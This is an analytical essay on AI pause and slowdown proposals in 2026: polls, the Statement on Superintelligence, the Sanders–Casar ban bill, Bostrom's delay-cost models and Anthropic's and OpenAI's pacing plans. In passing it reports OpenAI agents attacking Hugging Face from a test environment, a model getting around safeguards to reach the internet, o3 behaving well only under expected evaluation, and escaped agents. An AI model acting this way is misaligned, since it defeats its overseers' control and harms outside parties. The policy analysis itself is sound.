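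Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. A treaty would need a definition, or at least a measurable substitute such as MIRI's compute ceiling. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

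Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Such restrictions can slow China's AI development without its consent, which the AI Futures Project would want if talks failed. But they also give China another reason to build up its own chip industry, which would be harder for foreign inspectors to monitor than the few companies that make most AI chips today.

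## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

Critics say that a halt has no political support. MacAskill's donor thought stopping AI would never happen, and MIRI's treaty drafters concede that the political will is missing. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, tried to show that many people do want a halt.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single sentence with a short preamble. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", lasting at least until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the 2023 letter, the Statement sets no time limit and does not restrict weaker AI.

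### The signatories

The first signatories had little in common politically. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, also listed Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson, and reported more than 29,000 signatures soon after the launch. By July 2026 there were 71,390, more than twice the total for the 2023 letter. These included 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. Because people choose whether to sign, the count is weak evidence of how common the view is among scientists or the public.

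The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the statement when it launched. Some of them object less to its goal than to acting before others do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office.

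### What would end the prohibition

Critics complain that nobody could tell whether the world had met the two conditions. Estimates of the danger range from 1 to 2 percent (Belrose) to 99 percent or more (Yampolskiy). A few pessimists could keep the prohibition in force forever if a broad consensus means nearly every expert, while researchers employed by AI companies could help to end it if a bare majority is enough. The wording also requires scientists to agree that development *will* be safe, so a proven method of alignment would not be enough if careless companies might not use it.

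Public buy-in is even vaguer, because the Statement does not specify which country's public has to agree, or whether a poll, an election or a referendum would settle the matter. But this condition would let the public refuse a system for reasons that scientific consensus can't cover. The preamble lists economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity alongside extinction, and an aligned superintelligence that every scientist considered safe could still make people obsolete.

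The institute says it kept the Statement short to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. For that purpose, the Statement didn't need to be as precise as a law, and more precision would have lost it signatures, since Bannon and Hinton would probably not choose the same judges. The public might choose international scientific organisations or national government agencies, which came first and a very close second when the institute's pollsters asked who should determine the course of advanced AI.

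The objection about enforcement is harder to answer. The Statement does not mention enforcement, so Belrose's warning about global government applies to it too. MIRI's draft treaty, published a month later, is the fullest reply, since it relies on inspections and a coalition of states rather than a global government. But its compute ceiling would also stop much AI that is far from superintelligence, and the Statement's signatories have not necessarily agreed to that.

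### Slow down, pause or ban

Three days before the launch, the institute published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which reported a poll of 2,000 American adults. According to *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, the interviews took place online between 29 September and 5 October, and the margin of error was 2.2 points. Sixty-four percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible.

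The same share, 64 percent, wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, yet 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least 37 percent must therefore have supported both. These answers are consistent, since a person could accept either policy, but the poll can't show which one these respondents would choose.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey that asked 1,007 likely American voters from opt-in web panels to choose between pairs of policies. The policies included a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The survey ran on 10 and 11 June 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave American adults four options for the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026)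 describes a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, taken between 24 and 28 September.

| What the pollsters asked | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI in the US developing too quickly? | AP-NORC (Labow) | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| What should US companies do about the pace of AI? | Quinnipiac University Poll | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
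| Should there be an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe? | Future of Life Institute | 64% yes |
| Should companies wait to build smarter-than-human AI until they can show control? | AI Policy Institute | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | AI Policy Institute | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | AI Policy Institute | 21% ban, 66% standards |

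Voters prefer the ban to no regulation by 46 points but prefer mandatory standards to the ban by 45. The AI Policy Institute concludes that voters are objecting to the lack of rules more than they are calling for a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The 21 percent figure is not a sound measure of support for the Statement, though, because the ban in that question would stop every system more powerful than today's, whereas the Statement covers only superintelligence. The question that 82 percent agreed with, about waiting until companies can show control, is much closer to what the signatories asked for, but its weakness is that respondents did not have to give anything up by agreeing. Voters who chose the survey's standards, which included guardrails to stop AI from escaping human control,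 may have assumed that the guardrails would work. MIRI would say that nobody knows how to make them work for a superintelligence.

A majority supports refusing to build superintelligence until it is safe, but there is probably no majority for the broad limits that would make this enforceable. Support for a permanent ban looks even smaller. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 40 percent wanted development of "expert-level" AI to stop until it was proven safe and controllable, and only 17 percent wanted it never to be developed.

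The race objection persuades the public less than it persuades officials. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half thought the same of competing with China, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The pollsters asked about these goals separately, so some respondents might still put competition with China first if they had to choose.

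Not everyone who wants AI slowed down has alignment in mind. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Solving alignment would not reassure the larger group or the many people who fear for their jobs, so they might still support a halt after alignment was solved.

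### Whether people would vote on it

A large majority has little influence if few of its members care enough to change their vote. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74 percent expected AI to become a more important political issue than it is now, but they might still vote on other issues themselves. People who do want to vote on AI also lack an obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent thought neither could do a good job.

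The best evidence of how people vote on AI comes from the midterm elections of November 2026. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that voters helped pass 46 of 47 measures restricting data centre development. People will clearly vote against AI data centres near them, and Gallup found that 70 percent opposed having one built in their area. Opposing a local data centre does not mean supporting a worldwide halt, however. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative was a data centre whose AI had to meet safety rules.

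### Sanders and Congress

Sanders has done more than any other American legislator to try to turn the idea into law. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law. Its text cites both the 2023 letter and the Statement. In August he wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, demanding that they pause development and quoting their own safety pledges, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*.

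On 3 September he published an essay, *Pause AI Development NOW*, which opens with messages between escaped AI agents at OpenAI. The essay quotes Dwarkesh Patel, who replied that an immediate pause would make an AI takeover more likely. The same day, Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which includes a permanent ban and a temporary pause.

The bill would punish individuals with prison terms and companies with what Sanders's office calls the "corporate death penalty", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A new federal department would approve advanced models before release and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such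 as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Models have already deceived people in tests, so a strict regulator could ban some existing models.

The bill partly addresses the complaint that the Statement doesn't say who would decide whether its conditions are met, because a board of AI experts would advise the new department. But the department could end only the pause. The ban on superintelligence is permanent, so even a scientific consensus or a change in public opinion would not lift it unless Congress repealed the law. Sanders and Casar's ban is therefore stricter than the Statement's and, judging by the polls, less popular.

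Several people who work at AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks an "existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely outcome of the current path. Others who share the worry did not endorse it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement.

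On the day of Sanders's announcement, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a much milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Under the bill, a federal agency would publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred compulsory review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent. On that evidence, most voters want more than voluntary guidelines but would probably consider a permanent ban excessive.

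Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that Sanders's bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders declared the emergency on the Senate floor on 2 December, but the declaration had no legal force because only the president can declare a national emergency. His prospects are better in the new Congress, because Democrats won both chambers in November and will decide which bills get a vote. He plans to reintroduce his bill in January. He is also due to chair the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee, where he can hold hearings on AI. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, notes that Abdul El-Sayed, the newly elected senator from Michigan, has backed similar proposals.

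However, a Democratic majority alone could not override a veto from Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". An override requires two-thirds of each chamber, which would take many Republican votes. Republican voters are less opposed than their president. In the AP-NORC poll, 54 percent of them thought AI was developing too quickly, and 83 percent in the AI Policy Institute's survey agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it. Few Republicans in Congress have so far had to choose between those voters and Trump.

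Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives want potential Democratic candidates for president to take up the ban. But the next president will not take office until January 2029, and Kokotajlo expects AI to fully automate AI research by the end of 2027.

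## Nick Bostrom's calculation of what delay costs

Pollsters who ask whether companies should wait until AI is safe rarely mention what people would lose by waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and an aligned superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about misaligned AI, has tried to calculate how long a wait could be justified despite these deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in a risky operation but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

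Bostrom considers only the people alive today and asks which launch date would give them the longest and best lives. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. It gives no weight to people who might be born later, so it counts extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone now living.

### Now or never

Bostrom first compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 more years of life. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever x is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, x would have to be below 33 percent for launching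 to give people more years.

A reader of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that this calculation would rate a launch certain to kill 97 percent of humanity as slightly better than never launching, if it gave the survivors 1,400 years each. This follows because x can also stand for the share of people the launch is expected to kill, as Bostrom says in a footnote. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that his later models take more into account.

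### How long to wait

In the next model, people can choose the launch date. Until then, 2.5 percent of them die each year, the constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years. Safety research meanwhile cuts the risk of disaster by a fixed proportion each year. At 10 percent a year, for example, a risk of 20 percent falls to 18 percent after one year and about 16 percent after two. The best waits are:

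| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and research lowers it slowly. If research doesn't lower the risk at all, launching immediately is best, even at a starting risk of 95 percent. If research lowers it very quickly, waiting a year or two is enough.

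In Bostrom's calculation, when waiting is worthwhile, the acceptable risk at launch depends on how fast research reduces the risk, not on how high it was at the start. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, people should launch the AI when the chance that it kills everyone has fallen to about 19 percent. The signatories of the 2023 letter, by contrast, wanted systems to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

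Bostrom's refinements can lengthen or shorten the best wait. When the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, discounting the future by 3 percent a year raises the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. If people also value each extra year less the more years they already have, the best wait is 1.1 years. Bostrom thinks this last assumption describes most people, since few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

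### A simpler version

A simpler calculation, which counts only a person's chance of surviving to a good outcome, shows which numbers matter most. Let P be the risk of disaster at launch, m the chance that the person dies of something else within a year, and d how much waiting a year lowers P.

Launching now gives the person a chance of 1 − P. If everyone waits a year, the person has to survive the year and then the launch, so the chance is (1 − m)(1 − P + d). Waiting is better if

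(1 − m)(1 − P + d) > 1 − P

which rearranges to

d > m(1 − P)/(1 − m)

If P is 20 percent and m is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.8/0.99, so waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent, it has to cut the risk by about 2 points. A 10 percent cut in a 20 percent risk is also 2 points, which is why he finds such a short wait in that case.

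Bostrom's result depends heavily on the death rate he assumes. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1 percent of the world's population. Bostrom's rate of 2.5 percent gives the right average lifespan but far too many deaths in the next few years, because most people alive today will die decades from now. His formula for the best launch date uses the death rate at that date, so replacing 2.5 percent with 1 percent lengthens the best wait in the same case from eight months to more than eight years. Even someone who cared only about people now alive could therefore favour a pause of several years.

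### Medicine and growth

The argument for hurrying also depends on expecting a cure for ageing. If a successful superintelligence gave people an average of 60 more years instead of 1,400, the best wait in this case would be almost 11 years, even with the death rate Bostrom assumes.

Delaying ordinary medical progress does much less harm than the delay Bostrom models. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a one-year pause in science. Nobody's chance of survival changes until the missing research would have begun to affect patients, and people born after that live as if medicine were a fraction of a year behind. In Bostrom's model, by contrast, everyone who dies during the delay misses out on more than a thousand years of life.

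Cures might also arrive without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait would carry a lower risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. Yampolskiy's ban and MIRI's treaty would both allow narrow AI systems, so some medical research with AI could continue during a halt. One critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such cures are. Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then spread slowly. But a superintelligence's treatments might need trials too, and his model has the death rate falling on launch day.

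The economic cost of delay is harder to weigh against a risk of extinction. Bostrom cites a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the risk worth taking for faster growth depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable to people, and is much higher if AI also reduces deaths. In Bostrom's own models, making the future richer matters less and less beyond a certain point, because people who expect a wonderful future mainly want to be sure of reaching it.

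### Pausing at the last moment

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Companies would develop general AI quickly, then pause before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to speed up at that point, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help them. In his model, they cut the risk by 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on.

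If such a system existed today and had a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the best pause would be 1.3 years. At 5 percent it would be 3.6 months, and at 1 percent there should be no pause. These lengths come almost directly from Bostrom's assumption that research slows down at 3.6 months and at 1.3 years, and nobody knows when it would really slow down.

In a version of the calculation where people can also choose how fast to develop general AI, the best plan can be to hurry and then pause at the end. If general AI is five years away and the risk is 20 percent, it is best to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, 3.7 years earlier than otherwise. This resembles Dwarkesh Patel's wish to save a pause for a later stage, and is the opposite of what campaigners for an immediate pause want.

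The plan assumes that a system is harmless until somebody launches it. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from inside a test environment, so a system can do damage while researchers are still examining it. Pausing with a superintelligence already in the laboratory would be much more dangerous than pausing before anyone had built one.

Bostrom also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk at the time. The tests lengthen the average wait in some scenarios (from 1.3 to 3.2 years in one) and shorten it in others (from 6.3 to 4.2 years in one). They would be less useful for a system that behaved well only when being tested, as the late version of o3 did when it expected honesty to be rewarded.

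### If future generations count

The case for hurrying becomes much weaker if people not yet born matter too. In the simpler calculation, m becomes the yearly chance that humanity loses its future by other means, such as an engineered plague. If that chance is 0.1 percent and P is still 20 percent, a year's wait is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points, a tenth of the earlier threshold. If research kept cutting the risk by 10 percent a year, waiting would remain worthwhile for about 29 years, until the risk was below 1 percent.

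The 0.1 percent is only an illustration, and the answer depends on the figure chosen. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay will tend to make humanity safer if the danger from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and less safe if it is low. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent.

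Existing AI adds to the danger of waiting. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that pauses while its current systems remain hazardous. If safety research makes no progress, the pause only exposes people to that hazard for longer. If it does make progress, each month of the pause adds less danger than the one before, and later systems are safer too.

Bostrom's results change if people care even a little about later generations. One reader reran his model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come after them. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the optimal delay rose from 8 months to 11 years, and these people could still expect to live about 1,000 more years.

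Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected to the person-affecting view itself in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compared it to the outlook of someone who wants to live and doesn't mind killing others to do so, which he called "deeply sociopathic". Bostrom had already told another critic that he would not endorse the view all things considered but thought it was worth examining as part of a fuller ethics. He replied to Habryka that governments care much more about their present citizens than about people in the distant future. Bostrom is right about how governments spend money, but they can care less about future people and still care about them.

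Others think the benefits of AI can wait because they would still be available after a pause. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and sees about a 40 percent chance of an outcome roughly as bad as human extinction, or worse. At that level of risk, Thomas considers AI's potential secondary, because almost anything that held it back would only delay it. But people who die during the delay would never receive the benefits.

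### Consent

A heart patient who chooses to have an operation risks only their own life, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would risk everyone's. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's analysis leaves out the patient's own preferences and has a planner schedule the surgery. Many of the people whose lives would be at risk seem unwilling to accept it, since a majority in the Future of Life Institute's poll opposed developing superhuman AI before it was proven safe.

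Bostrom answered that people can analyse a decision without settling who should make it. He also noted that people may misunderstand their own interests. They may, but a competent patient can refuse an operation even when the surgeon's calculations are right.

The old, the ill and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, so Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. This holds only if they receive the treatments. Another reader pointed out that average life expectancy would hardly change if only billionaires received them.

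### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong. Several of his worries match Nora Belrose's, including overhang, development moving elsewhere and the growth of a totalitarian enforcement system. He adds that pausing too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, with less public oversight. A pause could also cause a recession, after which people might fight harder over what remained.

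A critic in the comments replied that many of these describe a failed pause, since campaigners have not got what they asked for if development continues in secret or algorithms keep improving. That is a fair defence of MIRI's treaty, which restricts algorithms as well as chips, but campaigners can't be sure of getting the version they want. The critic also doubted that any realistic global pause would have a fixed length, and expected it to last until governments agreed either that AI was safe or that they would accept the risk. In Bostrom's basic models, a single decision-maker chooses a date instead.

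He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. He compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. Officials might decide to launch next year, then find the immediate danger too frightening when the time came and postpone again. Even if each official was consistent, the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, so the risk of a permanent pause is greatest under a single dominant developer or a global agreement.

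One argument, made in November 2026, is that a pause could end the investment that makes superintelligence possible. Frontier AI needs enormous spending on chips and data centres, which investors finance because they expect better models to earn more. If a pause destroyed that expectation, they might withdraw their money and refuse to invest again.

A collapse in investment could lengthen a pause, but it is less likely to make one permanent. The finished data centres would still exist, and under most proposals companies could keep selling access to current models. Governments that wanted the technology could pay for it. The argument also conflicts with the objection about overhang, because if investment collapsed, far fewer new chips would be available when the pause ended.

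If a pause has even a small chance of becoming permanent, it must reduce risk by more to be worthwhile. Suppose a one-year pause has a 2 percent chance of never ending, and that never building superintelligence counts as losing the good outcome completely. With P at 20 percent and m at 1 percent, the pause would have to cut the risk by about 2.5 percentage points instead of 0.8. If future generations count and m is 0.1 percent, the threshold rises from 0.08 points to about 1.7. This objection remains strong for people who care about the distant future, provided they think humanity needs superintelligence for that future to be good. Yampolskiy would count a pause that never ended as a success.

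## The companies' 2026 call to slow down

In 2026 the leaders of several of the biggest AI companies came to support slowing AI development, but not halting it. In January Amodei wrote that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", because the method for building powerful AI was so simple and authoritarian countries would continue anyway. By September he was calling for a slowdown.

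### The June statement and the July letter

On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an account of how much of its development work it had handed over to Claude. Most of the account was about recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic thought could arrive before most institutions were ready. The company also wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that society and alignment research could keep up.

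Journalists disagreed about what this meant. Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) was one of many reports that took it as a call for a pause. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, read it as an appeal for international arms control. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* probably summarized it most accurately, reporting that the leading companies "should be ready to slow down".

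ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, objected to the headlines. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* points out that wanting the option of a pause is different from wanting a pause, and calls Anthropic's wording "deliberately vague". ControlAI is right on the first point. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would favour stopping only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop on the same terms. Anthropic proposed no date, but planned to spend the following months talking to officials, scientists, campaigners and rivals about how such an agreement could work.

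Anthropic supported a pause in principle, on the condition that everyone else agreed first. Hassabis had taken much the same position in January. It is harder to say whether the vagueness was deliberate, but Anthropic did write that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", which a company trying to avoid the subject would not have needed to say.

Anthropic expected a pause to be harder to verify than a nuclear treaty, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. That is true of small runs, but it is less clear for the largest ones, which need sites that are hard to hide.

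In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, signed an open letter supporting "pacing the frontier". Amodei later used the phrase in the titles of both his essays. The signatories could not commit their companies to anything, but they made it harder to dismiss a slowdown as something only outsiders wanted.

The same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents, and both companies partly blamed their reinforcement learning environments, Fortune (2026) reported in September. OpenAI has since added monitoring tools meant to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause it automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic said it had built something similar.

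### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind because of the faster progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. He thought every frontier company should behave as if the attack had been its own failure. He also wrote that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

His plan has three steps, which could happen in any order:

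1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, roughly the access that an employee has. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks.

2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree between themselves.

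3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking that anyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. This step is meant to make the second possible, because no company will hold back for long if it suspects that its competitors are cheating. The first step alone does not slow AI development.

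Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed a coordinated slowdown "within hours", according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, dissented. The quick agreement was a limited commitment, because those who endorsed the slowdown had promised to slow down only if the others did, and the coordination did not yet exist.

### The White House response

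President Trump rejected the plan, and Parekh writes that Washington called it a hoax. That same month, Trump gave his speech to the United Nations and the Treasury stated the race objection.

His administration was less hostile to oversight than this suggests. In early June, Trump had signed an executive order giving the government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful American models before release. On 29 September, the White House produced a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's name for AI in general). According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the accord advocated steps across the industry similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

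The order and the accord leave the pace of development to the companies. A review before release comes after a company has trained a model, and possibly after it has used the model for months to help build the next one. A voluntary accord could usefully put evaluators inside every willing company, but companies that want to agree on a limit to the pace of development need either a law or official permission to coordinate.

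### The November proposals

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security each time it started training the model or using it internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a model's release or its internal training and use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
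- **Embedded evaluators.** The first step of the September plan would become compulsory.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later models. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Companies could not train or deploy models above certain thresholds of capability without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

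In June, Amodei wanted regulators to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. By November, he also wanted them to be able to stop a company from training one or using it internally. A rule covering only releases would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they launched the attack from inside OpenAI.

The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. He argues that recursive self-improvement ranges from using AI to write code that filters data, which companies have done for years, to AI that designs its successor with no human involved. He thinks the second would be "dangerous and ill-advised". The waiting period is his way of separating the two without classifying every task.

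Such a rule needs a definition of a new model, because companies improve their models almost continuously. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a company regularly save a version of the model during training and send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies those exact weights. Nobody could use that version for anything but safety testing until the wait was over. The rule would apply to any version substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a company could not avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps. Training could continue during the wait, because stopping it would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing and would let unused algorithmic improvements build up.

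Anthropic has started on some of this voluntarily. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it can use it for safety and security work. It also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company wants the time to strengthen security and improve alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision.

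According to Parekh, Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse. It had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more. Amodei calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but that there should be limits on how capable a superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that these limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September,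 after one of them got around security safeguards to reach the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

Amodei would limit how fast AI improves, whereas Altman and Brockman would limit how capable it gets. Altman and Brockman's proposal is a conditional pause, because once AI reached the limit, companies would have to stop building anything more capable until somebody raised it. Someone would also have to decide how to compare AI with people. AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, which no mathematician had managed, so in some respects it was already well past any human level.

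### How much time the measures would buy

Forecasters have tried to work out how much Amodei's specific measures would contribute to the extra year or two he hopes to gain.

A waiting period doesn't stop research. Companies carry on with the newest model they are allowed to use, which is slightly worse than their newest model. A simple calculation shows what this costs. Suppose AI does all the research, and the speed of progress is proportional to the ability of the AI doing it. If companies always use the newest model, ability grows at a constant rate k. If the model they use is always a time w out of date, ability grows at a lower rate r, given by

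r = k × e^(−rw)

The last factor is how much weaker the older model is. If ability would otherwise double every six months, a 60-day wait stretches each doubling to about 7.2 months. Three doublings would take nearly 22 months instead of 18. This delay is longer than 60 days because each late model also delays the next one, which means the wait delays distant milestones more than near ones.

The AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed but behaves similarly. Lifland gives its estimates for two milestones, AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The last column shows the delay to superintelligence, which Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated with the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

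| Measure | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (60-day wait only) |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

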